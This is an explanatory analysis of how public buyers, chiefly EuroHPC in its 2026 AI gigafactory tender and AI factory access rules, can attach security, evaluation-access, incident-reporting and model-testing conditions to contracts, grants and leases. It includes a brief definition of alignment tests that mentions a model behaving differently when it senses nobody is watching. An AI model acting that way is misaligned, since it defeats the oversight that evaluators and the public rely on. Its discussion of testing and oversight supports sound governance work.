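# Safety and evaluation conditions in public procurement of AI computing power

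## Where a public buyer of AI compute can set conditions

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and governments now regularly buy that capacity. Public AI compute is computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or allocates. It includes state supercomputers, hours on private machines and, in a looser sense, data centres on land leased from the state. In Europe, a large share of the buying goes through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the European Commission, 35 states and three private partners. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts its budget for 2021 to 2027 at about €7 billion, including €2.1 billion for AI.

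When a state spends money on AI compute, it signs a contract, a grant agreement or a lease, and any of these can include safety conditions. For example, the other party might have to guard the building or let outsiders test a model. These conditions apply only to those who accept them, whereas regulation applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they take public money. The effect of a condition therefore depends heavily on who signed the agreement and where in the deal the condition appears.

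### Four kinds of deal

A public body that buys an AI computing system signs a contract with a hardware maker, or with an integrator that assembles the chips, network and software. The contract requires that supplier to deliver, install and usually maintain the system. If a national computing centre houses the system, a second agreement binds the centre. The firms and researchers who will later train models on the system have not yet signed any agreement at this stage.

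The state can instead buy access time, a share of the running hours of a machine that somebody else owns. It then signs a contract with the operator of the data centre, and the operator has the duties under it. EU law treats this as a purchase. A recital of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the main EU law on public contracts, defines acquisition as obtaining the benefits of supplies or services, with or without ownership. Access time also matters in the European tender for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models.

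With a grant, a ministry or computing centre awards computing hours or money to a company or university that wants to build a model. Many sovereign model programmes (state schemes that back a domestically built AI model) work this way. Of the four deals, only the grant is designed so that the party training the model signs it. Under the same recital, mere financing through grants falls largely outside the procurement rules.

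The last kind is a lease of public land, which US federal agencies have begun to offer to data-centre developers. The tenant takes on the duties under the lease. The tenant is sometimes an AI company, but often it is a property or cloud business that will rent the finished capacity to someone else. In that case, the company building the model is not a party to the lease.

Some programmes both buy computing power and allocate it. EuroHPC buys a machine from a supplier and then grants users time on it, so it can write conditions for the supplier into the purchase contract and conditions for users into the access terms.

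### Why a duty stops at the signatory

Suppose a ministry buys 10,000 chips under a contract that says nobody may release a model trained on them before testing it for dangerous capabilities. The chip supplier cannot carry out this condition, because it only delivers and perhaps maintains the hardware and never sees the models. A data-centre operator is better placed, since it knows how many chips each customer is using and can disconnect customers, but it does not normally inspect what they run and has no say over what they release. The developer could easily test its models before release, but it has not agreed to do so.

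The usual fix is flow-down, a contractor's duty to impose a condition on its own customers or subcontractors. In ordinary procurement, the main contractor imposes the condition on the subcontractors who make the parts. A compute operator mostly has to impose it on its customers instead. This is harder because subcontractors want the operator's business, while customers can take theirs to a competitor with fewer conditions.

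Under flow-down, the state also depends on the operator to enforce the condition, unless the contracts give the state a direct claim against the customer. The operator may be unwilling to sue or disconnect a client who pays its bills. The contracts also have to specify which models the condition covers. If the state has bought a fifth of a machine's hours, a condition limited to models trained in those hours is easy to justify, but a developer can avoid it by training in the other four fifths. Covering every model trained on the machine closes that gap, but it restricts how private customers use hours the state didn't pay for.

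### Four obligations

A security requirement requires an operator to protect the facility, its data and the models it hosts from theft, intrusion and access by barred users. The operator can meet most of this requirement alone, with guards, access controls and customer identity checks.

Evaluation access is a right for an outside body to test a model to a stated depth and at a stated time, either before or after release. The depth can range from putting questions through the ordinary interface to examining the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A clause that specifies neither depth nor timing is nearly worthless, because a developer could satisfy it by giving the outside body an ordinary public account a week after launch.

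Incident reporting is a duty to tell a named authority about specified harmful events within a set time. The duty is split between the operator, which will notice an intruder in the network, and the developer, which is more likely to learn that its model has helped someone carry out an attack.

Alignment tests check whether a model pursues what its developers intend, for instance whether it behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching. Capability tests measure what the model can do if it or its user tries. A model might be well aligned but able to write working malware, or badly aligned but too weak to do much harm.

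Apart from physical and network security and some of the incident reporting, these are jobs for the developer, but in three of the four deals the developer might not take part in the negotiations.

### One duty in four places

A duty to "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release" requires capability testing but not alignment testing, and it provides evaluation access only if an outside body does the testing. A drafter can put this duty in any of four places, and it becomes a rather different duty in each.

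A buyer can make a safety condition an eligibility criterion, which applicants must meet to take part. It might read: "The applicant has a written procedure for testing models for dangerous capabilities and applied it to its latest release." An applicant that meets this criterion on the closing date has made no commitment about its next model. After that date, the criterion mainly exposes applicants to a penalty for lying. Under the EU Financial Regulation (Regulation 2024/2509, on EUR-Lex), which governs EuroHPC's purchases, fraudulently or negligently misrepresenting the facts behind an eligibility criterion can count as grave professional misconduct and exclude a company from later EU awards.

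If the duty is only an award criterion, a quality on which competing bids are scored, a bidder can skip it and make up the points elsewhere. Say the buyer gives 10 points out of 100 for "the quality of the bidder's plan to test, before release, each model trained with the purchased capacity", and 50 points for price, with the cheapest bid getting all 50 and the others proportionally fewer. Bidder A has no plan and the lowest price. Bidder B has a perfect plan and costs 25% more, so it gets 50 ÷ 1.25 = 40 points for price and 10 for the plan, which ties with A's 50. If the bids are otherwise equal and B charges any more than that, A wins without a testing plan. A minimum score for the plan would prevent this. The winning bidder's plan is binding only if the contract includes it.

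The buyer can make the duty enforceable by writing it into the contract as a performance clause, which applies while the contract runs: "Before releasing any model trained with the capacity supplied under this contract, the contractor shall test it for the capabilities listed in the annex and send the buyer the results 30 days ahead." If the contractor breaches the clause, Article 132 of the Financial Regulation lets the responsible official, after hearing the contractor, suspend payments, end the contract, or cut the price in proportion to the seriousness of the failure. Article 138 adds exclusion from future awards for significant deficiencies in meeting a contract's "main obligations", if these led to early termination or contractual penalties or came to light in an audit. To make exclusion a real threat, a drafter should probably name testing as a main obligation and attach damages to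 it. The clause doesn't bind a developer that releases its model a month after the contract expires, unless the clause is written to outlive the contract. If the contractor sells chips, the clause has nothing to apply to.

Access terms are the rules a user accepts in return for computing time. A term such as "The user shall not release a model trained in this allocation until it has sent the centre the results of the listed tests" binds the developer directly, so no flow-down clause is needed. If the user breaches it, the centre can close the account, withdraw the unused hours and refuse the next application. There is often no price to cut, since many users pay little or nothing. The centre's leverage therefore shrinks as the hours run out, and is smallest when training has finished and the model is ready for release, which is when the duty matters. Allocating time in instalments helps somewhat,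 as does requiring a user in breach to repay the value of the hours.

How much access terms can achieve also depends on who needs the computing time. Bas and Acelas argue that decisions about allocating compute are a key point of intervention, but they also give reasons to expect the largest developers to be out of reach. In 2024, EuroHPC's rules reserved up to 20% of the hours on its AI-equipped machines for AI and data-intensive work, split among many users, although companies could also apply for other categories. Mistral, the best-known French developer, already had a supply of computing power through Microsoft. The machines have changed since then, but the reasoning still holds, because a developer with its own chips can avoid the terms by not applying for public computing time.

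### The link to the subject matter

EU law limits what a public buyer may ask for. National and local authorities buy under Directive 2014/24/EU, which requires award criteria and performance clauses to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning what the authority is buying. Article 67(3) defines this link broadly, so a criterion qualifies if it relates to the works, supplies or services in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle. This includes how they are produced or traded, even where this leaves no trace in the product. Article 70 (2020 text) applies the same test to performance clauses and requires the authority to announce them in the call for competition or the procurement documents.

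Under the announcement rule, a buyer who forgets the testing clause cannot simply add it once the bids are in. The Financial Regulation does not let the parties negotiate the published criteria or minimum requirements, even in procedures that involve negotiation.

The leading case began in August 2008, when the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply and manage coffee machines. It wanted coffee and tea with two private labels, EKO for organic farming and Max Havelaar for fair trade, and it offered points for other ingredients, such as milk and sugar, that carried them. It also required bidders to show how they met "criteria of sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business". The European Commission sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-368/10* (2012) went against the Netherlands, but on grounds that leave public buyers considerable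 freedom to set conditions.

The Court of Justice accepted that a buyer could award points for fair trade. Fair trade concerns the terms on which an importer bought the beans, and the Court held that an award criterion need not describe the substance of the product, citing an earlier ruling that let a buyer favour electricity from renewable sources. North Holland's criterion was acceptable in this respect because it covered only the ingredients for this contract, not the bidders' general purchasing policy. The province's mistake was to award points for the labels themselves, without listing the standards behind them or accepting other proof. The Court classed the fair-trade requirement on coffee and tea as a performance condition, but did not rule on whether it was lawful, because the Commission had raised the point too late.

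The demand for socially responsible business was the least successful condition. The province had placed it among the minimum requirements for bidders, next to turnover and insurance, and had worded it generally, without tying it to this contract. The 2004 directive then in force, since replaced, had a closed list of what a buyer could examine when judging technical ability, which did not include social responsibility. The Court of Justice also found the wording too vague for reasonably informed bidders to know what they had to prove.

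The case suggests that requiring bidders for an AI compute contract to "have a responsible AI policy" is about the worst way to write a safety condition in an EU tender. The requirement concerns the company as a whole, has little to do with technical ability, and doesn't make clear what would satisfy it. A duty to run listed tests on each model trained with the purchased hours is much easier to defend. The case's rule on labels also applies to security certificates, but the 2014 directive has relaxed it. A buyer may now require a particular label if its criteria relate to the purchase and the buyer accepts equivalents.

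The case leaves open whether a condition can cover what a customer makes with a product after the state has paid for it. That question matters more for AI than it did for coffee, because fair trade concerns how the beans reached the supplier, while a testing duty applies to models that customers later train on the machine. The directive's definition of a life cycle includes use, which helps the buyer. But a bidder could argue that a model is a separate product belonging to somebody else, and that a contract for racks and chips has no more to do with it than a contract for printing presses has to do with the books. That objection seems fairly strong for a bare hardware purchase and weaker for access time that the state buys specifically so that developers can train models. A buyer can improve its position by describing the subject matter of the contract as computing time for training models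 under stated safety conditions.

Setting conditions in the access terms can also avoid much of the argument over the subject-matter test for public contracts. A state that owns a machine, or has already bought the hours, buys nothing when it allocates computing time, so the test does not apply. Equal treatment and state aid rules still do. Access terms are therefore the most direct place to set duties that only a developer can perform, and the place where procurement law imposes the fewest constraints.

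### Security conditions in EuroHPC's purchases

The Financial Regulation sets similar limits. Under Article 170, selection criteria may concern only a bidder's legal, financial and technical capacity, and quality criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. When a member state accounts for at least half the value of a joint purchase, the EU side may apply that state's procedural rules instead, if they are equivalent to its own.

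Article 136 separately allows conditions on security grounds. The Commission must first indicate, normally in the decision that releases the money, that a particular award procedure affects security or public order, which expressly includes the integrity of digital infrastructure. The official in charge may then set conditions on the entity, including its country of establishment and who controls it, and on the activity, such as where equipment comes from and where the work takes place. The official may also add security requirements based on a risk assessment. The conditions can cover subcontractors and can last for the full life cycle of the contract or grant. They must be strictly necessary for security or public order and may not unduly restrict competition.

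This is a solid legal basis for requiring security measures and reports of intrusions. It fits evaluation access and alignment testing less well, because an official would have to argue that an untested model is itself a risk to public order. That argument is easier to maintain for a model that can help with cyberattacks than for models in general. The article also covers only contractors, grant beneficiaries, affiliated entities and subcontractors, which leaves out a company that only rents time from the contractor. If that company receives EU money under a grant agreement, it becomes a beneficiary and the article can apply to it.

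### The pending reform

None of this had changed by late 2026, but on 9 September the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the three procurement directives. According to the Commission's press release, which the Norwegian site Europalov reproduces in *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), quality would normally make up at least 30% of the score, and security and resilience would count towards it. Buyers could go below 30% if they explained how else they would ensure quality. The proposal would also allow buyers, and in some cases require them, to address risks to cybersecurity and public safety. In late October, FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) was still urging Parliament and the Council to amend the text.

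The subject-matter link seems likely to survive in a looser form. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, a law firm's reading of a leaked draft, reports that indirect connections would count as well as direct ones. If that wording lasts, it would help a buyer defend a testing duty on models that an operator's customers train. The draft also adds a new ground for excluding bidders too unreliable to address security risks, which the firm expects to be hard to apply consistently. The firm notes that such legislation can take up to two years. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft mentions a common procedure through which the Commission could adopt technical specifications, award criteria and performance clauses, which could in principle produce standard clauses for compute.

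### Contracts, grants and leases in the United States

A US federal agency buying for its own use follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and by statute it may restrict competition only as far as its needs, or another law, require. The agency therefore has to explain why it needs a condition, whereas a European buyer has to show how the condition relates to the purchase. Federal contracts routinely extend conditions to subcontractors. The Defense Department's standard cyber clause, for instance, has long required contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass the same duty to subcontractors who handle protected information. A breach can also cost far more than the contract price, because a contractor who knowingly bills the government while hiding a material breach faces triple damages under the False Claims Act.

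Grants follow separate rules, and recipients must pass the award terms on to any organisation they fund. The terms need a basis in statute. In a 2013 case about groups fighting AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court also held that the government may not use a grant to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. A duty limited to models built with the grant would be easier to reconcile with that ruling than one covering everything the company publishes.

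The terms of a federal land lease, which is neither a purchase nor a grant, depend on the statute that authorizes the agency to lease land and on what the agency can negotiate as landlord. The agency's strongest sanction is eviction, but a tenant with billions of dollars of equipment on the site will have lenders who insist on notice and time to fix any breach. An agency that wants to end a lease over an untested model would need to have listed that as a breach in the lease when it signed.

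## The tender for European AI gigafactories

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids to build and run up to seven AI gigafactories. The Council of the EU defined these facilities in law in January, when *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC's founding regulation. A gigafactory must be able to handle very large AI models from development to large-scale use, and the recitals link it to the "next generation of frontier AI models". EuroHPC will not own the machines. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), it and the participating states will buy access time from the winning consortia. The consortium that operates a gigafactory therefore signs the public contract, and most developers who train models there will be its customers.

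### What the public buyers get

EuroHPC measures size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Newer chips count for more; Nvidia's Vera Rubin, for example, counts as 7.26 units. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of EuroHPC's existing AI machines, has about 24,000 units, so even the smallest gigafactory would be slightly larger when it opens. The call divides the seven facilities into two lots.

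| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in Phase 1 | 25,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Minimum size in Phase 2 | 75,000 units | 100,000 units |
| EU payment per facility, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment, Phase 2 (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The main rules for the purchase are in Article 12b, which the January amendment added to EuroHPC's regulation. Paragraph 5 limits the EU's payment to 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment and requires participating states to at least match it. Computing equipment includes chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the initial software, but not the building or the running costs. The EU and the states together would normally pay for access time worth up to about a third of the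 equipment spending. In Lot 2, the cap could well keep the EU's payment below the full €1 billion. A consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive that amount, while EuroHPC puts the total investment in a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more.

Only the Phase 1 money, about €1 billion from the EU, is firm. The rest depends on the next EU budget, which member states have yet to agree on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*. The widely quoted total of €30 billion is even less certain. It combines a maximum of €10 billion in public money with €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*.

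The public buyers pay nothing until a gigafactory is ready to operate, which must happen within 18 months of signing. They then pay in instalments for five years at agreed prices. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the member states' negotiators settled on joint purchasing after reworking the Commission's draft to fit the EU's financial rules. In an FAQ published before the July call, EuroHPC JU still offered consortia a choice between selling access time and receiving support for their capital costs. The call kept only the sale of access time.

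The public share of the hours will probably be small. Suppose a Lot 1 facility opens with the minimum 25,000 units and charges €2 per unit-hour. Over five years it would have about 1.1 billion unit-hours to sell, and the €200 million from the EU and the states would buy 100 million of them, or 9%. At €1 per unit-hour, the share would be 18%. A condition that covered only models trained in the public hours would therefore not apply to most of the facility's computing time.

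EuroHPC is also buying services in three layers. Layer 1 is direct access to the hardware for expert teams. Layer 2 adds a managed platform with the usual programming tools for developing models. Layer 3 is finished AI services, such as hosted models that a ministry or small company can use without AI specialists. In Lot 1, half of the first contract's hours go to Layer 3 and half to the two lower layers. In Lot 2, 40% go to Layer 3 and 60% to the lower layers. If a public buyer wants to train a large foundation model, the operator must try to provide the capacity in one undivided block, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

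### Deadlines and bids

Bidding for Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) originally set a 12 November deadline for all bids. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says Lot 1 received a longer extension because some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. A consortium can bid only if the state that would host its gigafactory has promised money, so delays in that state's budget procedures can prevent a bid. Creatives Unite counts eighteen participating member states.

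Agence Europe reported at the launch that EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027. That schedule now looks tight for Lot 1. EuroHPC treats the bids as confidential and will disclose nothing about the award until it has notified the bidders. After that, it may release parts of a bid if someone requests public access, with commercially sensitive passages removed. Outsiders may therefore never see the full security plan that a winning consortium promised to follow.

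### Who may control and run a gigafactory

EuroHPC restricted who can take part in the tender under Article 136 of the Financial Regulation, which allows conditions on security grounds. Consortium members may come from any country on a list that includes the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China. The conditions are stricter for the lead company.

This company, the coordinator, represents the consortium and signs the contracts. It must be incorporated in the EU and controlled by EU companies and EU nationals. EuroHPC defines control broadly to include majority ownership, traced up to the ultimate owners, veto rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial ties that give someone decisive influence. The bidder declares who owns the coordinator, an EU validation service checks the declaration, and the coordinator must report later changes immediately.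 If a contractor comes under the control of an ineligible country, such as through a takeover, EuroHPC may have to terminate the contract.

A second company, the hosting entity, operates the site, although the coordinator can take on some of the work. The hosting entity must be established in a member state, and the site must also be in a member state. The January regulation's definition of a hosting entity contains no ownership test. A European subsidiary of a foreign company could therefore apparently fill the role, provided the bidder could show that foreign law would not give anyone unauthorised access to the facility.

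Qualified staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must do the critical work inside the EU, including system administration, maintenance, data handling, disaster recovery and management of privileged accounts. EuroHPC bans consortia from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. It allows other subcontracting to such companies if the bidder shows that this will not weaken EU jurisdiction over the site.

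Under the data-residency condition, the operator must store and process in the EU all data from the gigafactory's core activities, including logs, metadata and telemetry, and keep the data under the jurisdiction of a member state. This condition and the rules on ownership and staff mainly guard against foreign governments using their own courts or security laws to access data or models in Europe.

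EuroHPC leaves much of the standard for protection against theft and hacking to the bidder. The bid must describe the site's security layers, the work of the team that monitors the network, and a plan for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The operator must be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, a common standard for managing information security, or have a dated plan for getting certified. EuroHPC also wants separate, closed-off environments for sensitive customers. It does not set a specific protection level for model weights, so evaluators have to judge whether a bidder's measures would stop a well-funded attempt to steal them.

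For sensitive work, such as defence-related research or simulations of critical infrastructure, the consortium must add further safeguards and align fully with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The call does not cover classified information. National laws implementing NIS2 require most large data-centre and cloud providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These laws apply regardless of the gigafactory contract's terms. They cover incidents that affect the provider's own networks and services, such as an intrusion, but not harm that a customer's model causes elsewhere.

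The legal status of these conditions is a little confusing. EuroHPC lists them all as minimum requirements, so it must reject a bid that does not comply, and the winner must comply for the whole contract. But it treats only the rules on the coordinator, the hosting entity and the location as eligibility criteria. It assesses the others through the award criteria, where evaluators score how well a bid meets them. A bidder with a weak plan for screening users may therefore lose a few points and still win the contract, although it would then still have to screen them.

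### Screening the users

The operator must screen every request for access, across the whole capacity of the site. If a proposed agreement with a customer from outside the EU "might raise concerns" about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, the operator needs prior approval from a public governance body. The legal bases for this are Article 136 of the Financial Regulation, Article 12b(18) of the EuroHPC regulation and Article I.18 of the framework contract.

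Each gigafactory will have such a body, consisting of the Commission and the member states that fund the site. Besides approving sensitive access agreements, it must authorise substantial changes to the gigafactory's ownership, finances or legal structure, and significant shifts in its purpose. It also regularly monitors what types of users the operator admits and how the operator screens them. But if it finds the screening too weak, it can only "suggest" additional measures under the specifications.

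EuroHPC softened the rules on foreign users before the launch. In June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of non-binding slides, limited access to users from countries whose companies could join a consortium. The July specifications instead open the facilities to a "global user base" and mention eligibility conditions for users without listing them. The slides also gave the decision on high-risk customers to EuroHPC, but the specifications give it to the governance body.

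The wording does not specify who decides whether a request might raise concerns. The operator will see the request first, and it earns money by accepting requests. The body's regular monitoring offers some protection, but the body might discover a doubtful customer only after that customer has finished training a model.

Screening is also limited to the customer's identity. It could keep out a front company for a hostile government. But once a customer has passed, the specifications don't require the operator to find out what kind of model the customer is training or whether anyone will test it before release.

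### Large cloud firms as anchor customers

A consortium that has to finance several billion euros of equipment needs customers early, and EuroHPC expects some of them to be very large. EuroHPC allows anchor customers, such as the big American cloud companies, to take a block of capacity, run it themselves and sell services on it to their own clients. These customers are exempt from the sovereignty and data-residency conditions for their block. They are responsible for the data in that block, but the operator still has to prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the underlying infrastructure.

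EuroHPC justifies the arrangement by arguing that specialised cloud providers can help a gigafactory start early and become viable, particularly in Phase 1. In return, bidders must present a plan with a timetable for reducing their dependence on these customers and serving more of the European AI sector. Evaluators score this plan as part of the business model. The specifications do not cap the share of a gigafactory that anchor customers may take.

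The exemption does not cover the duty to supervise and screen "final end-users", which EuroHPC applies to the entire facility "without exception", expressly including capacity that a cloud company manages or resells. Otherwise, a customer whom the governance body had refused could rent the same chips from the cloud company. The sovereignty rules protect data and operations from foreign interference, and a client who chooses an American cloud service has arguably accepted some exposure to American law. But a barred user on the same machine is a risk to other people, so the client's consent is not enough.

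To carry out this duty, an operator will need a flow-down clause in its contract with each anchor customer. The specifications do not settle whether the operator checks the end-users itself or relies on the cloud company's checks. It would be hard for the operator to do the checks, because cloud companies are reluctant to hand over client lists and can have thousands of clients, some renting chips for an afternoon. If the cloud company does them, the operator needs a right to inspect the results, and the governance body would be monitoring the work through two companies.

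### What security is worth in the scoring

EuroHPC evaluates bids in two parts. Part 1 gives 40% of its weight to technical quality, 20% to potential impact and 40% to financial feasibility. Most of the security conditions fall under one technical criterion, "Quality of service, including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness". This criterion is worth up to 15 of the 100 technical points, or 15 × 0.4 = 6 points in Part 1. Speed benchmarks, which measure how fast the machine trains and runs well-known models, are also worth up to 6 points in Part 1. EU added value, which includes the use of European technology, is worth up to 60 of the 100 points for potential impact, or 60 × 0.2 = 12 points in Part 1.

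Part 2 produces the final ranking with this formula:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

X1 is the Part 1 score. X2 scores the number of chips and the quality of the services, worth 50 points each. X3 scores the price of computing power, with 100 points for the cheapest bid and proportionally fewer for the others. The 6 points for security and service in Part 1 therefore become 3 in the final score.

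Minimum scores narrow the differences further. A bid needs at least 9 of the 15 points for security and service to stay in the competition. This should remove very poor plans, but it also limits the difference between surviving bids on this criterion to 6 technical points, or 1.2 points in the final score. The table gives the same calculation for other criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum in the final score | Largest gap between two bids that pass |
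|---|---|---|
| Price | 25 | No minimum score |
| Number of chips | 12.5 | 10 |
| Layer 3 services | 6.25 | No minimum score |
| EU added value | 6 | 2.5 |
| Security and quality of service | 3 | 1.2 |
| Speed benchmarks | 3 | 1 |
| Supply-chain security | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose Bidder A scores 15 for security and service, while Bidder B just passes with 9. If B is the cheapest and A charges 5% more, A gets 100 ÷ 1.05 = 95.2 points for price. The 4.8 points it loses lower its final score by 1.2, which cancels its advantage on security. Bidder B could also catch up in Lot 1 by offering about 6,000 more H100-equivalents than A (roughly 830 Vera Rubin chips), as long as its offer stays within the range that earns points. The prospect of winning the tender therefore gives bidders only a weak incentive to exceed the minimum on security.

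Some of the same measures also earn points under other criteria. Evaluators consider data residency and EU control of operations under EU added value, safeguards against leaks and physical damage under the general quality of the proposal, and risks from foreign subcontractors under supply-chain security. A bidder with strong protection against foreign interference can therefore gain more than 1.2 points. A bidder whose main strength is protecting model weights from theft gains less from these other criteria, because they favour sovereignty.

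The 15 points for security and service also cover user support and general service quality, so a good help desk could partly make up for a mediocre security plan. EuroHPC has not published how the points are split. It did publish a detailed scale for sustainability, which rates a facility "excellent" if its total electricity use is at most 1.10 times what the computing equipment needs. This measure counts for a quarter of the sustainability score. There is no comparable scale for resistance to intrusion or the quality of user screening, which are much harder to measure than energy efficiency.

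### Conditions on the models

A gigafactory could quickly train a model subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second at ordinary 16-bit precision, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. On these assumptions, a Lot 1 facility with the minimum 25,000 units would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

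EuroHPC requires every gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act. This adds little for customers' models, because the Act already applies and its duties for general-purpose models fall on the company that provides the model, not on the data centre where it was trained. An operator can therefore meet all its own duties while a customer neglects testing. If a gigafactory offers its own model, the operator may be the provider and so have those duties itself.

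The specifications come closest to addressing AI safety in their description of Layer 3, where EuroHPC wants operators to offer "trust" services. These include guardrails, safety compliance tools and auditing tools for the AI Act. Guardrails are typically filters that block certain requests to a model or certain answers from it. A public authority that uses a ready-hosted model could benefit from these tools. But EuroHPC is buying them as optional products and does not oblige developers to use them, so a company that trains its own model directly on the hardware can ignore them.

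The trust services may nonetheless count for nearly as much as security in the scoring. Layer 3 services earn up to 25 points in X2, and three of the eight items EuroHPC lists for evaluators to examine are trust services. If all eight had equal weight, the trust services would be worth about 2.3 points in the final score, compared with 3 for security and quality of service combined. This is only a rough estimate, because EuroHPC has not published weights for the eight items.

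The specifications do not require anyone to give an outside body access to a model, to test models for dangerous capabilities or alignment, or to report harm caused by a model. Such duties could still be added in the framework contract with the consortium, or in the access terms under which EuroHPC and the states will pass on their computing hours to researchers and companies.

### The framework contract and the technical audit

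EuroHPC will sign one framework contract with each winning consortium and then make purchases through specific contracts. Annex 3 of the specifications, where the model framework contract should be, contains only a title page, but other passages describe some of the contract's content. The contract sets the general terms for hosting and operating a gigafactory and includes a service-level agreement. Article I.18 is a basis for the prior approval of sensitive users. The contract also has rules on conflicts of interest and a formula for adjusting prices in later purchases.

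These passages do not show what the contract provides on audits, reports of security incidents, suspension of access, or termination for reasons other than a change of control. The Financial Regulation's remedies for breach of contract apply in any case. EuroHPC can use them against a consortium that fails to screen users, because it has made the conditions of the call binding throughout the contract. It cannot use them to enforce a duty that appears in neither the call nor the contract.

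Bidders accept the model contract by submitting a bid, which leaves little room to add a major new duty afterwards. The best opportunity may come with Phase 2, when EuroHPC will sign new specific contracts and will allow the expansion only if the consortium has met its obligations. Up to four-fifths of the EU's money for each gigafactory depends on this step. If the framework contract includes security or model testing among those obligations, a consortium that neglects it could lose €400 million or €800 million.

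The technical audit gives EuroHPC another point of control, because a gigafactory must pass it before starting Phase 1 and receiving its first payment. The specifications describe the result rather than the method. By the audit, the operator must have configured and deployed the facility with the chips required for Phase 1 and made it ready to start work. EuroHPC will carry out a further audit after the expansion, when the consortium must have installed the remaining chips in line with its bid.

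As described, the audit mainly checks that the promised machine exists and runs. The specifications do not mention a simulated attack, an inspection of the screening system or any review of models, and at start-up there may be no customer models to review. But an auditor who compares the site with the full bid would come across the promised security measures. EuroHPC could make the audit a much stronger safeguard by publishing a list of security tests that the site must pass before the first payment.

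### Industry's objections

In a letter in March, four months before the call, the industry group EAIF (2026) argued that it was inconsistent to open publicly funded capacity to non-European companies, above all to the large cloud providers whose dominance the project was meant to counterbalance. It wanted EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small companies and research institutions. Under its proposal, any allocation to a non-EU entity would need prior approval and have to serve European strategic interests.

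EuroHPC adopted part of this in July. It required prior approval only for agreements with foreign customers that might raise concerns, and it allowed the cloud companies to be anchor customers. In effect, it defended allowing anchor customers on commercial grounds and cited the requirement to broaden the customer base over time. The commercial argument has some force, because the EU and the states are paying for a small part of the capacity and the consortium has to sell the rest. But EAIF's rule would have been simpler to enforce, since an operator can establish where a customer is based more easily than whether it "might raise concerns".

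The gigafactories will still depend partly on American companies. Every chip in EuroHPC's conversion table is an American design, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC expects a European-controlled software stack within four years of start-up, but only encourages bidders to consider European chips.

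EAIF also warned that the deadlines for state funding would be hard to meet, particularly for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets, and called for more flexible ways to contribute. EuroHPC kept the requirement for firm national commitments. In November, it gave Lot 1 bidders until February because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures, which suggests that the warning was right.

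## European AI factories and the contest for a 400-billion-parameter model

An AI factory is one of EuroHPC's own supercomputers, or the AI-equipped part of one, together with its data centre and support services. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 AI factories across Europe in February. Unlike most developers in a gigafactory, users of an AI factory can apply directly to EuroHPC, which sets their access terms. EuroHPC also has a legal mandate to be selective about the models it supports.

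### Trustworthy, ethical and in line with Union values

*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* created the AI factories by amending EuroHPC's founding regulation. Under the new Article 16(2a), only proposals to develop "trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" in line with Union values are eligible for access.

The regulation does not define "trustworthy" or "ethical". "Union values" presumably means the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. These would rule out a system for the mass surveillance of a minority, but they are much less help in assessing a general-purpose language model, which people can put to good or bad uses that the proposal doesn't mention. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI had published a more usable standard, a set of seven requirements for trustworthy AI that included human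 oversight and technical robustness, and it later turned them into a checklist. The Council did not refer to either document.

Parliament's version required proposals to be in line with "Union rules and values", according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The Council only had to consult Parliament on this law, and the final text mentions only values. Users must obey EU rules anyway, so leaving out "rules" has little legal effect, but including it would have given assessors something definite to check a proposal against.

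The criterion also applies only to the proposal. Article 16(2a) doesn't oblige anyone to check, after EuroHPC has granted the hours, whether the finished model matches the proposal. The criterion may not cover all the hours either. The EU's share of each machine's time is at most 50%, and most of the rest belongs to the states that co-finance it. Article 16(2a) requires EuroHPC's Governing Board to set access conditions in accordance with Article 17, which deals with the EU's share, so a state could argue that the criterion doesn't bind its own allocations.

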